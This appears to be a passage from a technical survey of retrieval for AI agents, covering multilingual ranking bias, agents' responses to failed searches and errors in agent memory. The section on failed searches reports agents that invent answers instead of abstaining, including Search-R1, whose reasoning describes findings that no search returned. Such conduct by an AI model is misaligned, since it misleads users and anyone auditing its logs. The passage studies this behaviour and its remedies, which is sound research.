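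Ideally, language would only break ties between equally relevant texts. In the formula above, an s of 0.01 would be enough for that. The English version of a text would still outrank its French translation, but an irrelevant English text would outrank a relevant French one only if their values of r were within about 0.01 of each other. Even this small preference is of little use to an auditor searching multilingual logs, because the incriminating message could be in any language.

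### Queries that mix languages

Bilingual people often use two languages in one query. In *Code-Switching Information Retrieval*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) rewrote English queries by hand so that part of each was in Chinese or Japanese, and kept the documents in English. The table shows ranking quality for the original and English-Chinese queries on two of their datasets, each with about 50 queries.

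| Model | Arguments: original | Arguments: mixed | COVID-19 research: original | COVID-19 research: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5-large-v2 (trained for English) | 42.5 | 22.9 | 66.6 | 50.4 |
| multilingual-E5-large | 49.3 | 42.8 | 71.6 | 56.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 55.0 | 50.0 | 54.7 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 75.8 | 68.6 | 94.7 | 89.7 |

Every model in the table did worse with mixed queries, and the English model's scores fell the most on both datasets. Part of the problem is that a model trained for English splits a Chinese word into fragments that it represents poorly. Zeng and colleagues added common Chinese words to e5-large-v2's vocabulary and gave each one the average vector of its English translations. This raised the model's score for mixed queries from 22.9 to 38.6 on arguments and from 50.4 to 64.3 on COVID-19 research, close to its scores for the original queries. The same method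 helped less with Japanese, where the score on arguments rose only from 22.9 to 27.0.

Zhu, Huang and Kan (2026), in *When Does Mixing Help?*, found that mixing languages often improves a search. They embedded a query and its translation separately and took a weighted average of the two vectors, rather than mixing words. They tested this with BGE-M3 on 35 pairs of languages, searching documents in one language, in the other, and in both. In 88 of these 105 settings, the best weighting beat the better of the two single-language queries.

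The two studies are compatible because the effect of mixing languages in the query depends on the language of the documents. Mixing helped in every setting without English documents, raising ranking quality by an average of 0.95 points out of 100. It made almost no difference on average (−0.04) with English documents, the only kind Zeng and colleagues searched. An average of two full translations also contains the whole question twice, while a query with mixed words contains it once.

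The gains are slightly overstated because Zhu and colleagues picked the best of five mixing ratios for each setting after seeing the results. They found firm statistical evidence of a gain in 66 of the 105 settings. The largest gain was 2.9 points, for Arabic documents and an equal mixture of Arabic and English. Someone with an Arabic archive could therefore try averaging the embeddings of each Arabic query and its English translation, which takes one translation and one extra embedding per search.

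### Rerankers add their own bias

*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2026) found that rerankers have a language bias similar to that of embeddings, even though a reranker reads the query and each passage together. The researchers asked questions in 13 languages and used BGE-M3 to find 50 passages for each in Wikipedia articles in the same 13 languages. A reranker then chose the best five. With the BGE reranker, most of the chosen passages were in English or the language of the question. The paper gives the share as around 60% in one place and more than 70% in another.

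The English Wikipedia is the largest and may have the best passages, so that share doesn't prove bias. To check, the researchers sorted the 50 passages by language and had the reranker choose up to five within each group. A language model then wrote a separate answer from each group, and the researchers kept the best one. They scored each answer by the fraction of the correct answer's three-letter sequences it contained. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average score rose from 48.9 with ordinary reranking to 63.6.

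This overstates what a better reranker could achieve. The researchers picked the best answer by comparing each one with the correct answer, and the best of several attempts beats a single attempt even if the attempts differ only by luck. Still, some useful passages were clearly among the 50 and didn't reach the top five. For a question about who plays the blue lady in *The Fifth Element*, the reranker filled the top five places with uninformative passages in the question's language. It ranked the passage that answered the question tenth, and the language model made up an answer.

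Wang and colleagues then retrained the rerankers. For each training question, they had four language models answer from one passage at a time, and counted a passage as relevant, regardless of its language, if the answers were good. They made sure passages from every language were considered. With about 17,000 examples, the retrained BGE reranker chose languages in proportions much closer to those of the best answers, but the Llama model's score rose only from 48.9 to 49.9. Training instead on a similar number of ordinary multilingual search examples lowered the score slightly.

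In the Arabic-English tests, the reranker was a smaller problem than the search. When the search's 20 results included a passage with the answer, the reranker kept one in the top five for 87% to 97% of questions.

### Equal numbers from each language

The simplest remedy is to search each language separately and take the same number of results from each. In the handbook, taking one English and one French text would return A and D, and the guest would get the password. Amiraz and colleagues took ten Arabic and ten English passages for each question. Overall Hits@20 rose by about 3% to 5% with BGE-M3 and about 20% with multilingual-E5, with no significant loss when the question and document were in the same language.

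This method doesn't change the embeddings and needs only a language label for each document. It suited these collections because half of the documents were in each language. If only 1% were in Arabic, half of the places would still go to that 1%. With 14 languages and 20 places, each language would get one or two. Amiraz and colleagues don't resolve such cases. They also measured the gain before reranking, so some of the recovered passages might still not reach the language model.

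### Subtracting a language vector

SHIFT, the method that gives the paper its title, changes the stored vectors instead. For French documents and English queries, it computes

V = average of (vector of the French version − vector of the English version)

over many pairs of translations. The two versions of a text mean the same, so the meaning largely cancels and V contains mostly the difference between the languages. The program then subtracts V, or a fixed fraction of it, from the vector of every French document before adding it to the index. In the handbook, this replaces the French part of D's vector with the English part. Its score rises from 0.776 to 0.976, which puts it first. Queries need no change, so searches take no longer.

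Jang and colleagues computed these vectors from 533,000 English passages and their machine translations. They tested six embedding models with English queries on four multilingual collections. Multilingual-E5-large improved the most, from an average ranking quality of 0.633 to 0.737 out of 1. BGE-M3 barely changed, from 0.715 to 0.717.

They also tried centring, which subtracts each language's average vector from its embeddings. The average difference between translations equals the difference between the two languages' averages, so SHIFT moves the French average to the English one. Centring moves both averages to zero, which also removes whatever they have in common. It raised multilingual-E5-large's score to 0.721 but lowered BGE-M3's to 0.703.

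These results probably overstate the benefit to users. Three of the four collections consist of translated passages, and the tests count every translation as a separate relevant result, so a method scores well by returning the same passage in many languages, even though one or two copies would usually be enough. The researchers also chose how much of V to subtract using results from the same collections, though every amount they tried was better than none. They then used the same settings on a collection of Chinese and Russian documents that weren't translations of each other. Multilingual-E5-large still improved, from 0.409 to 0.448, but the average for the six models rose only from 0.473 to 0.484.

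SHIFT depends on correct language labels. On the Chinese and Russian collection, an automatic detector labelled only about half of the documents correctly, and the score for multilingual-E5-large fell from 0.448 to 0.421. Developers also have to compute new vectors whenever they change the embedding model, but they may not need a separate index for each query language. When Jang and colleagues moved all documents towards English and then searched in up to 14 languages, multilingual-E5-large's average score still rose from 0.521 to 0.695.

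### Alignment training

The remaining option is to retrain the embedding model so that translations get nearly the same vector. Hong and colleagues did this with only about 2,800 examples, each consisting of an English query, an English passage that answers it and a translation of the passage. They combined two losses. One is the kind of loss described in the first section, but it pairs the English query with the translated passage, so language no longer helps the model to recognise the right passage. The other compares the two versions of the passage number by number. It converts each vector into a list of positive numbers that add up to 1, calls the two lists P and Q, and measures how far they are from their average M:

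JSD = ½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two lists of probabilities, and is 0 when they are identical. Training minimises the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). Hong and colleagues report that search improved greatly in two-language collections and stayed as good or got better in a single language.

How much a model gains from training on translated sentences depends on how well its languages are already aligned. Goworek and colleagues trained two models on up to 1,000 pairs of translated sentences for each pair of languages, then tested them on a collection in 14 languages. For XLM-R, a general language model not trained for search, the share of queries with the right document in the top 100 rose from 1.6% to 68.0%, and most of its language bias disappeared. For Nomic Embed v2, the share stayed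 at 88.6%. It fell to 84.4% when the researchers instead trained the model on queries and documents from the collection.

Retraining changes every vector, so the developers must embed all documents again and rebuild the index. Translating all documents into English would avoid mixed ranking, but the results vary. When Goworek and colleagues tested this with multilingual-E5, the share rose from 77.5% to 94.7% on a collection where the "translations" were the original English texts, but fell from 48.3% to 19.5% on one where they used machine translation.

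| Remedy | Best result with multilingual-E5 | Result with a better-aligned model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers per language | Hits@20 up about 20% | Up 3–5% (BGE-M3) | Wastes places if languages are many or uneven |
| Subtracting a language vector | Ranking quality from 0.633 to 0.737 | 0.715 to 0.717 (BGE-M3) | Language labels, translated texts, new index |
| Translating all documents | Right document in top 100 from 77.5% to 94.7% | 88.6% to 92.2% (Nomic) | Translation, with large losses on one collection |

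A team with documents in two languages can first try retrieving equal numbers from each, which doesn't require changing the index. With many languages, subtracting a language vector is more practical. A team choosing a new model can avoid much of the problem by testing how well candidate models rank documents in different languages together before it embeds anything.

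## What do AI agents do when a search returns nothing useful?

An agent that receives only irrelevant passages can say it doesn't know, search again, answer from what its language model learned in training, or answer from the irrelevant passages. In tests with the supporting evidence removed, most agents rarely said they didn't know, and wrong answers were common.

### One bad result, step by step

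Suppose the visitor's assistant from the first section is an agent, and a guest asks it for the Wi-Fi password, which isn't in the office handbook. The agent's model writes a query, the search returns the texts on staff passwords and on signing in at reception, and both texts go into the model's prompt.

The model then writes either a new query or an answer. An answer such as "Sign in at reception to get the Wi-Fi password" sounds reasonable and draws on both texts, but that instruction isn't in the handbook. Finally, the agent acts on the answer, perhaps by sending it to the guest, saving it as a note, or searching for "reception Wi-Fi sign-in", which would bring back more texts about reception.

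### The same questions with and without their evidence

Chandradevan and colleagues measured how often agents make mistakes when writing the answer. They used 257 questions from Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real Google queries, and 300 from HotpotQA, whose questions require linking two articles. The agents searched 21 million Wikipedia passages with BM25 keyword search instead of embeddings.

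Each agent answered every question with the full index and again with a reduced one. To reduce the index, the researchers removed all passages from the articles that supported the answer, about 30 per question, and any other passage containing the answer. The search still returned a full list. The researchers checked all 266,969 passages that agents saw in the runs with the reduced index and found the answer in none, so an agent could be right only by using what its model had learned in training.

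In further runs, the tool returned a short message instead of passages whenever the index lacked the relevant information. The message said that the search had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. The researchers controlled when it appeared, so it was never a false alarm.

The table shows results for questions with a hole, averaged over the two question sets. The Qwen3 models are open models from Alibaba, and Search-R1 is an older Qwen model trained to search. The remaining runs ended without an answer.

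| Agent | Normal search: "unknown" | Wrong | Right from memory | Failure message: "unknown" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 82% | 4% | 94% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 62% | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 50% | 12% | 57% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 52% | not given | 14% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 41% | 32% | 3% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 51% | 41% | 4% | 47% |
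| Search-R1 | 0% | 96% | 4% | 1% | 94% |

With normal search, 65% of the wrong answers contained words copied from an irrelevant passage. The scoring program checked for particular wordings and counted some correct answers as wrong, so the rates of wrong answers are upper limits.

The message worked very well for the Qwen3 models and fairly well for Haiku. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory whether or not they received it. They were often right, but the questions were about Wikipedia articles, which the models had probably seen in training. Models can't answer from memory when the question is about private information they have never seen, such as an office's Wi-Fi password.

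Search-R1 searched more after the failure message, 4.6 times per question on NQ instead of 2.9, and then answered anyway. In 72% of the runs where it received a failure message and answered incorrectly, its reasoning described a finding that no search had returned. After four failure messages in a row, for example, it wrote "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius." That is true in *Hamlet*, but a reader of the agent's log would wrongly believe a search had confirmed it.

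### How to word the message

The researchers compared five messages. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Haiku answered "unknown" on average.

| What the tool returned | "Unknown" |
|---|---|
| Normal passages | 24.4% |
| A warning that the results might be irrelevant, followed by the passages | 29.2% |
| An empty list | 79.4% |
| A code meaning "no result" | 79.5% |
| The code and an explanation | 83.7% |
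| The code, an explanation and a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown" | 92.5% |

Removing the passages had the largest effect, and a warning did little while they were still there. The suggestion made the biggest difference for Haiku on NQ, raising "unknown" answers from 34% with the explanation alone to 70%. It also cut Qwen3-8B's searches on HotpotQA from 4.1 per question with the explanation alone to 1.7.

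Developers can also use the system prompt, which the model reads before the question, to tell agents to answer "unknown" if the results contain no supporting evidence. When the researchers tried this with the Qwen3 models and Haiku, the average rose only from 24.4% to 32.3%. For Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the instruction worked better than the failure message, raising the average from 1.4% to 17.3%.

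But for Opus, the instruction mostly removed correct answers. On NQ, its right answers from memory fell from 41.6% to 22.2% of runs, while its wrong answers fell only from 52.9% to 50.6%. The instruction is worth using when every answer needs a source, but not when the user just wants correct answers.

A strict instruction can also make a model decline questions it could otherwise answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to answer only from the text it received. Given three true but off-topic passages, it declined all 147 questions, including ones it answered correctly without any passages.

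### Training that rewards guessing

Search-R1's behaviour probably comes from its training, which gave 1 point for an answer that matched the correct one and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right scored p points on average, while "unknown" scored 0, so even a wild guess was the better choice.

In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with Search-R1's method and tested it on questions whose evidence they had deleted. Within 100 training steps, its abstention rate fell from 47% to between 3% and 14%.

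Their remedy subtracts a penalty λ for a wrong answer, so that answering earns more than abstaining only if

p − λ(1 − p) > 0, or p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With λ = 0.1, the threshold is about 9%.

A common training method undoes this. It compares several attempts at the same question and divides the differences in their scores by the spread. If some attempts abstain and the rest are wrong, both the differences and the spread are proportional to λ, so λ cancels out and a tiny penalty has the same effect as a large one. When Yang and colleagues used this method with λ = 0.1, the model soon abstained on 61% to 79% of questions it could have answered. They avoided the problem by leaving out the division.

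*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) also trains search agents to treat declining to answer as a valid final action. Developers who can use a model only through its maker's service can't retrain it, so a failure message is an attractive option for them.

### Can the tool detect the failure itself?

A real search tool doesn't know which questions have a hole, so Chandradevan and colleagues also tested four detectors that decide after each search whether to send the failure message:

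- **Score statistics:** a small statistical model examines 14 features of the BM25 scores, such as the gap between the first score and lower ones.
- **Cautious reranker:** a reranker scores each passage against the query, and the tool reports failure if the best score is too low. The researchers set the cut-off so that at most 5% of answerable practice questions triggered a false refusal, meaning a failure message the agent shouldn't have received. The score statistics had the same limit.
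- **Looser reranker:** the same method with a limit of 10%.
- **Language-model judge:** Qwen3-8B removes every passage that couldn't support an answer, and the tool reports failure if none remain. This detector had no limit on false refusals.

The table shows results with Qwen3-8B as the agent, with NQ first and HotpotQA second in each cell. Recall is the share of questions with a hole for which the agent received at least one failure message. False refusals are the share of answerable questions for which it received at least one.

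| Detector | Recall | False refusals | "Unknown" on questions with a hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 15% / 12% |
| Score statistics | 16% / 37% | 5% / 7% | 26% / 26% |
| Cautious reranker | 26% / 39% | 4% / 6% | 29% / 32% |
| Looser reranker | 46% / 61% | 8% / 11% | 45% / 45% |
| Language-model judge | 61% / 71% | 28% / 34% | 54% / 57% |
| Perfect detector | 100% / 100% | 0 / 0 | 91% / 97% |

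If an agent responds to the message, better detection leads fairly directly to more "unknown" answers. The language-model judge caught the most holes but also withheld useful results. When the judge was used, accuracy on answerable HotpotQA questions fell from 32% to 24% for Qwen3-32B and from 54% to 45% for Haiku.

Agents that search repeatedly also give a detector more chances to be right or wrong. On NQ, Haiku searched about four times per question and Qwen3-8B about once. Using the score statistics, the detector had higher recall for Haiku (46%) than for Qwen3-8B (16%), but false refusals were also more common for Haiku (14%) than for Qwen3-8B (5%).

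### Does this apply to embedding search?

An agent sees the text a search returns but not how the search found it, so it should respond in much the same way to a failure message from an embedding search. The detectors' settings can't be reused, because BM25 scores and cosine similarities have different scales. When the researchers replaced the BM25 scores with cosine similarities from an e5 embedding model, but still found the passages by keyword search, recall with Qwen3-8B was slightly lower, at 14% on NQ and 30% on HotpotQA. A later section discusses how well similarity scores indicate a failed search.

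Embedding search and BM25 will also return different irrelevant passages, and those from embedding search may be more convincing because they resemble the query in meaning. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) compared the two methods on only five questions that a document didn't answer. The system invented answers to four with embedding search and two with BM25.

Larger tests show that agents using embedding search also often fail to notice when a search misses. Yang and colleagues used an e5 embedding model to search the same Wikipedia collection as Chandradevan and colleagues. Every model Yang's team tested abstained from answering only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present.

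*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six models from 2026 on very hard questions, using an embedding index from which the researchers had removed every document that supported an answer. With four attempts per question, the models found the right answer to an average of 26.1% of questions without a search tool, but only 6.2% when they searched this index. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. Part of the drop may come from the prompts, which may have made some models less willing to guess when they searched. Without search, models were told to make their best guess when uncertain, while with search they were told to research carefully and cross-check.

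When agents in the same study searched the full index, more than half of their queries were based on their own ideas rather than on anything they had found. After a failed search, they often just reworded the query. Rewording can bring up an answer that was ranked too low, but here the answer wasn't in the index.

### More searching, less abstaining

Some questions have no answer in any index. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath et al., 2026) tested nine models on 594 such questions and 594 similar ones with answers. Some of the unanswerable questions were about the future, some contained a false assumption, and others lacked necessary details. The models could search Wikipedia with an E5 embedding model.

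With search, models correctly answered 68.8% of answerable questions, up from 55.5% without it, but they abstained on 47.7% of unanswerable questions, down from 54.7%. When asked for the latest coordinates of Atlantis without search, Kimi-K2 replied that nobody had ever shown the city to exist. After one search, it gave the coordinates of a rock formation in Mauritania.

Extra searches soon stopped helping. OpenAI's o4-mini handled 57.4% of all questions correctly without search, 60.9% with a limit of three searches and 60.1% with a limit of 19. The researchers measured the cost as

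cost per correct response = total of (tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches) / number of correct responses

This rose from 722 without search to 4,661 with up to three searches and 9,120 with up to 19.

To see what noisy results do, they gave six models four different sources to search:

| Source | Correct answers | Correct abstentions | Cost per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
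| Wikipedia from 2025 | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Wikipedia from 2018 | 71.1% | 47.9% | 900 |
| Live web search | 72.3% | 46.5% | 902 |
| General web pages without Wikipedia | 70.1% | 50.1% | 2,607 |

Each correct response cost 3.6 times as much with the general web pages as with the 2025 Wikipedia. Xie and colleagues attribute this to extra searching, though the cost also includes reading the results. Abstention barely changed, perhaps because consistently poor results suggest that a question has no answer. Live web search gave the most correct answers but the fewest correct abstentions.

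Abstaining is also hard because people mostly write down what they know. Many pages discuss possible sites for Atlantis, but few say that its location is unknown. Only 13% to 22% of the documents that models retrieved for unanswerable questions gave any sign that the question had no answer. Models abstained 89% to 99% of the time when all the retrieved documents gave such a sign, and 16% to 20% of the time when none did.

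To supply the missing evidence, the researchers wrote ten documents per question explaining why the information was unavailable and added them to the index. Abstention rose by only 3.6 percentage points, possibly because the new documents ranked too low to reach the models. Telling the models that a question might be unanswerable raised abstention more, from 50.2% to 60.2%, but lowered correct answers by 1.5 points.

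Newer models have the same problem. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun et al., 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 889 questions that require several steps, one of which is impossible. Searches used an E5 index, and the models were given no hint that they could decline. Search reduced the share of questions declined for the right reason in nine of the ten models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's share fell from 31.6% to 17.0%, and GPT-5.4's from 28.5% to 25.2%. The exception, Qwen3.5-397B, also had the best result with search, 42.9%. When models did not decline for the right reason, they mostly invented an answer or used up their eight searches without giving one.

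### How a plausible passage changes an answer

Irrelevant passages can do harm even when the right passage is also in the prompt. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how misleading a passage is by giving a model only that passage and telling it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage didn't contain the answer:

distracting effect = 1 − probability of "NO-RESPONSE"

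A value near 1 means that the irrelevant passage almost always misleads the model. The irrelevant passages that an embedding search ranked highest had the largest effect on average, and adding a reranker made the top results even more distracting. Better search returns fewer irrelevant passages, but the model has more trouble recognizing the remaining ones as irrelevant.

The researchers then put a distracting passage next to one with the correct answer. Passages with a distracting effect above 0.8 lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points in seven models. For example, they asked which film featured the song "On the Road Again". One passage correctly linked it to *Honeysuckle Rose*. The other explicitly called it a misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B, a small model, still answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

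Repeating a false claim makes the problem worse. Yang and colleagues left the correct evidence in their index and added eight paraphrases of a false claim. Each search returned only three passages, so the copies could fill all three places. Qwen2.5-7B then found the correct evidence for only 20% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, compared with 53% when there was one false copy. It gave the false answer 31% of the time when it found the correct evidence and 70% of the time when it didn't. Search-R1 also stopped sooner, after 1.9 searches instead of 2.5, because the copies seemed to settle the question.

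Even an unrelated sentence can interfere with a model's answer. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is". This lowered the model's raw score for "Berlin" by 1.1, which would cut the odds of that word to about a third if the other scores stayed the same. They traced part of the effect to a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, which shifted some attention from the question to the irrelevant text and contributed less to the right answer. Blocking about ten of these heads (roughly 1% of each model's total) from reading the added text restored 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks. The main analysis used five older open models, and the heads may work differently in newer ones.

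### Do stronger models resist better?

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models on 11 datasets, adding either a random document or a misleading text that a language model had written for the question. The table shows scores out of 100 on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts.

| Model | No added text | Random document | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|
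| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 73.7 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 75.0 | 64.0 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 70.0 | 68.0 | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 60.0 | 45.0 | 8.1 |

The three smallest models did worst with misleading text, so ability helps somewhat. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model without added text, lost 50 points, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 13. These models date from 2025, and real search results may be less misleading than text written to mislead. Lee and colleagues also gave models tools such as search and a calculator. The tools improved results with clean prompts, but when the prompt contained distracting text, models did worse with tools than without them.

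Size alone didn't help in Yang and colleagues' test either. Eight false copies changed 61% of the previously correct answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 63% of those from the 32-billion-parameter version. But in Amiraz and colleagues' test, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model lost 6 points, while the 3-billion one lost 11. This may understate the larger model's advantage, because the researchers gave each model passages chosen to distract it. The passage about *Smokey and the Bandit II* had an effect of 0.97 on the small Llama model and 0.04 on the large one. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), which tests agents with noisy tools, also found little connection between reasoning ability and resistance to noise.

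Training on bad search results is a more direct remedy. Amiraz and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on sets of highly distracting passages, and half of the sets also included a relevant passage. When the prompt contained no relevant passage, the model's accuracy on new Natural Questions items rose from 12.8% to 32.0%, because it relied more on what it had learned in earlier training. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that documents without the answer lowered the model's scores by 30% to 40%, and that training on questions with irrelevant documents reduced the drop to 10%. Both results measure correct answers, so they don't show whether the models also got better at saying they had no answer.

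## How do retrieval errors affect an agent's memory?

If a search of an agent's memory misses a note, the agent may give a wrong answer, but the note is still there for the next search. A false note can do more lasting damage, because later searches may return it as evidence.

### The memory cycle

Suppose the visitor's assistant keeps notes about the office. Its memory works in five steps:

1. Extract: a language model picks out what is worth keeping from a conversation, such as "The guest Wi-Fi password is heron-42."
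2. Store: the program saves the note with its embedding.
3. Update: the program compares the new note with older ones on the same subject, then merges them, replaces one or keeps both.
4. Retrieve: when someone asks a question, the program searches the notes and puts the top k into the model's prompt.
5. Use: the model answers or acts.

Some systems use embedding search to update memory as well as to retrieve from it. *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares each new record with the three most similar ones in memory, then merges it into one of them or adds it separately. The system retrieves up to six records to answer a question.

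A miss during an update can leave outdated information in memory. Suppose the office changes the password to osprey-17. If the heron-42 note is not among the three most similar notes, the program adds the new note without removing the old one, and a later search may return either password.

The program can also merge similar notes about different things. *MEMTRACE* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in Mem0, an open-source memory system. A man named Dave had said he went to a car show "last weekend". When he later mentioned a different show, Mem0 changed the date in the old note to "last Friday", which erased the record of one of his two visits.

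### The missing condition

*MemFail* (Garg, Song et al., 2026) tested four memory systems on invented facts. One was that a woman called Amara sends postcards to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. The systems had to say whether she would write one now, on holiday at a coastal resort far from where she grew up, and the right answer was no.

The search returned two notes, one about Amara writing to the teacher "only during certain visits to places" and one about the stack of postcards she keeps. The model answered "Maybe". The condition about her hometown was in the memory store, but not in either note.

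The extraction step made this failure possible. The original sentence contained both the habit and its condition, but the general note kept only a vague version of the condition. That note closely matched a question about postcards, a teacher and a trip, and it was true, so it gave the model no clear sign that anything was missing.

Storing whole conversations avoids splitting facts in this way. Garg and colleagues tested this with a simple system that saves conversations unchanged and ranks them by cosine similarity. It did best on conditional facts like Amara's, but worst on questions that require facts from several conversations.

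For example, Carlos adores rainy afternoons, they prompt him to bake banana bread, and banana bread makes him post cheerful photos. These facts appeared in separate messages. The question was what he ends up doing on the afternoons he adores. One memory system found only the first fact, and the model chose a wrong answer. The fact about the photos has little in common with the question except Carlos's name. A second search for "banana bread" would have been more likely to find it.

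Three of the four systems use embedding search. The fourth, StructMem, retrieves part of a graph of linked facts. It did well on chains like this one but poorly on questions such as which hats to pack for a trip, which depend on several separate preferences. Retrieving more notes helped with these preference questions but made little difference elsewhere.

### General, incomplete and outdated results

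Deng and colleagues recorded the operations of four memory systems processing long, artificially generated conversations. This let them trace a wrong answer to the step that caused it. A language model then summarised Mem0's failures. The table gives three examples of Mem0's retrieval errors.

| Error | What the store held | What the search returned |
|---|---|---|
| General notes outranked a specific one | Calvin had recently got a Ferrari | Vague notes about vehicles and about Calvin |
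| Incomplete set | A blazer to collect from the dry cleaner's, and two notes about boots from Zara | Only the note about the blazer |
| Outdated note preferred | A count of 27 bird species, and a later count of 32 | The count of 27 |

In the first case, the model could answer only that Calvin had got some vehicle. In the second, it counted one item to collect or return.

Ranking by similarity makes all three errors likely. A general note about Calvin and cars resembles a question about Calvin's car, so the search may return it even if it doesn't contain the answer. The search also scores each note separately, so it doesn't favor a complete set of notes. Notes with counts of 27 and 32 species probably have almost the same embedding, and cosine similarity ignores their dates, so the search may return the outdated count. If a user talks about birds every week, many similar notes also compete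 for retrieval.

A more elaborate search doesn't necessarily solve the problem. EverMemOS, another of the four systems, combines keyword and embedding search and then reranks the results. Its reranker sometimes ranked old notes about a plan above the latest note on whether the user had booked anything.

These examples come from automatic diagnoses, which Deng and colleagues warn may contain minor inaccuracies. When they tested the method with GPT-5.4 on Mem0 failures that people had labelled, it identified the correct error type in 70% of cases. The examples also don't show how common each error is.

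### Planting errors in a memory

To measure the effects of memory errors, Jiang and colleagues planted them deliberately. They used 20 sets of long conversations containing text and images, and chose questions that their system had answered correctly. They then introduced one error at a time and asked again:

- For a miss, they moved the records with the answer below the cut-off, so the model did not receive them.
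- For a distraction, they left those records in place and moved two others from below the cut-off to the top of the list. These were the two most similar to the question. The control test used the two least similar ones.
- For an error in the notes, they removed or changed a fact when the system first wrote the record. They then ran the rest of the conversation, including every later update. The control test reordered the record's sentences without changing any facts.

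| Planted error | Cases | Wrong answers | Wrong answers in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed records | 289 | 45% | no control |
| Distracting records | 320 | 8% | 8% |
| Fact removed from record | 130 | 28% | 3% |
| Fact changed in record | 133 | 45% | 2% |

More than half of the answers were still correct when the search missed a relevant record. Other records may have contained the same fact, and the system also reads further down the search results when its answer cites no evidence found in the records.

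In the tests with changed facts, the error rate was 12% when another record or image supported the right answer and 71% when none did.

Later updates corrected only a fifth of the changed facts, and the rest were still in memory at the end of the conversation. When a changed fact led to a wrong answer, the model quoted the altered record as evidence 97% of the time. Requiring an agent to cite its notes therefore gives little protection if the notes are wrong. When the model checked its own answers without being told they were wrong, it found no problem in two-thirds of these cases.

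### Why did distracting records do no harm?

The distracting records caused no measurable increase in failures. The 95% confidence interval for the difference from the control was −4 to +4 percentage points, so a large effect is unlikely under these conditions. But in a test from the previous section, distracting passages lowered accuracy even when the right passage was in the prompt.

The choice of distractors probably explains part of the difference. In the earlier test, the researchers selected passages that had already misled the model. Jiang and colleagues selected records only for their similarity to the question, and a record can be on the same subject without suggesting a competing answer.

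Because the control also placed two extra records at the top of the list, the experiment compared similar records with dissimilar ones and did not measure the harm from adding irrelevant records in general. Some of the 8% of answers that went wrong in both versions may have changed because of the added records, and others by chance.

The tests also always kept the right records in the prompt. In an ordinary search, an irrelevant record can push a right one out of the top k, and missing records did much more harm in these tests than irrelevant ones.

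Finally, Jiang and colleagues left out questions that the model should decline to answer, where distraction can matter a great deal. Garg and colleagues asked, for example, whether Noah Brooks eats shellfish, when the memory contained only the fact that Yuki Tanaka avoids it. Retrieving more notes brought in more facts about other people. The model sometimes said it didn't remember the person in the question but then answered from someone else's habits.

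### Does the search fail, or the model?

Two benchmarks seem to disagree about whether agents mostly fail to find memories or fail to use them properly. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% to 62% of errors in three memory systems occurred after the search had retrieved the relevant memory. *Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that retrieval misses were the largest category of error, even for strong systems.

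Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. MemSyco-Bench tests whether an agent gives a user's past statements too much weight. For example, a user might say that their school taught them the Great Wall is visible from space, and later ask whether that is true. The agent can easily find the old statement because it closely resembles the question, but it is harder for the agent to avoid treating the statement as evidence.

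Mem2ActBench contains 400 requests, such as "book that flight", that leave out necessary details. The agent has to find the details in earlier conversations and fill them in when it calls a tool. These requests give the search little to match, so it is more likely to miss the details.

Xiang and colleagues also examined four older memory benchmarks, which use different tasks, and found the opposite pattern. The agent lacked the necessary evidence and answered wrongly on 47% to 66% of all questions, but answered wrongly despite having the evidence on only 6% to 14%.

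Shen and colleagues divide errors into five types: missed evidence, evidence retrieved but not used, invented default values, corrupted long values and the wrong choice of tool. With five types, missed evidence can be the most common error and still account for less than half of the total.

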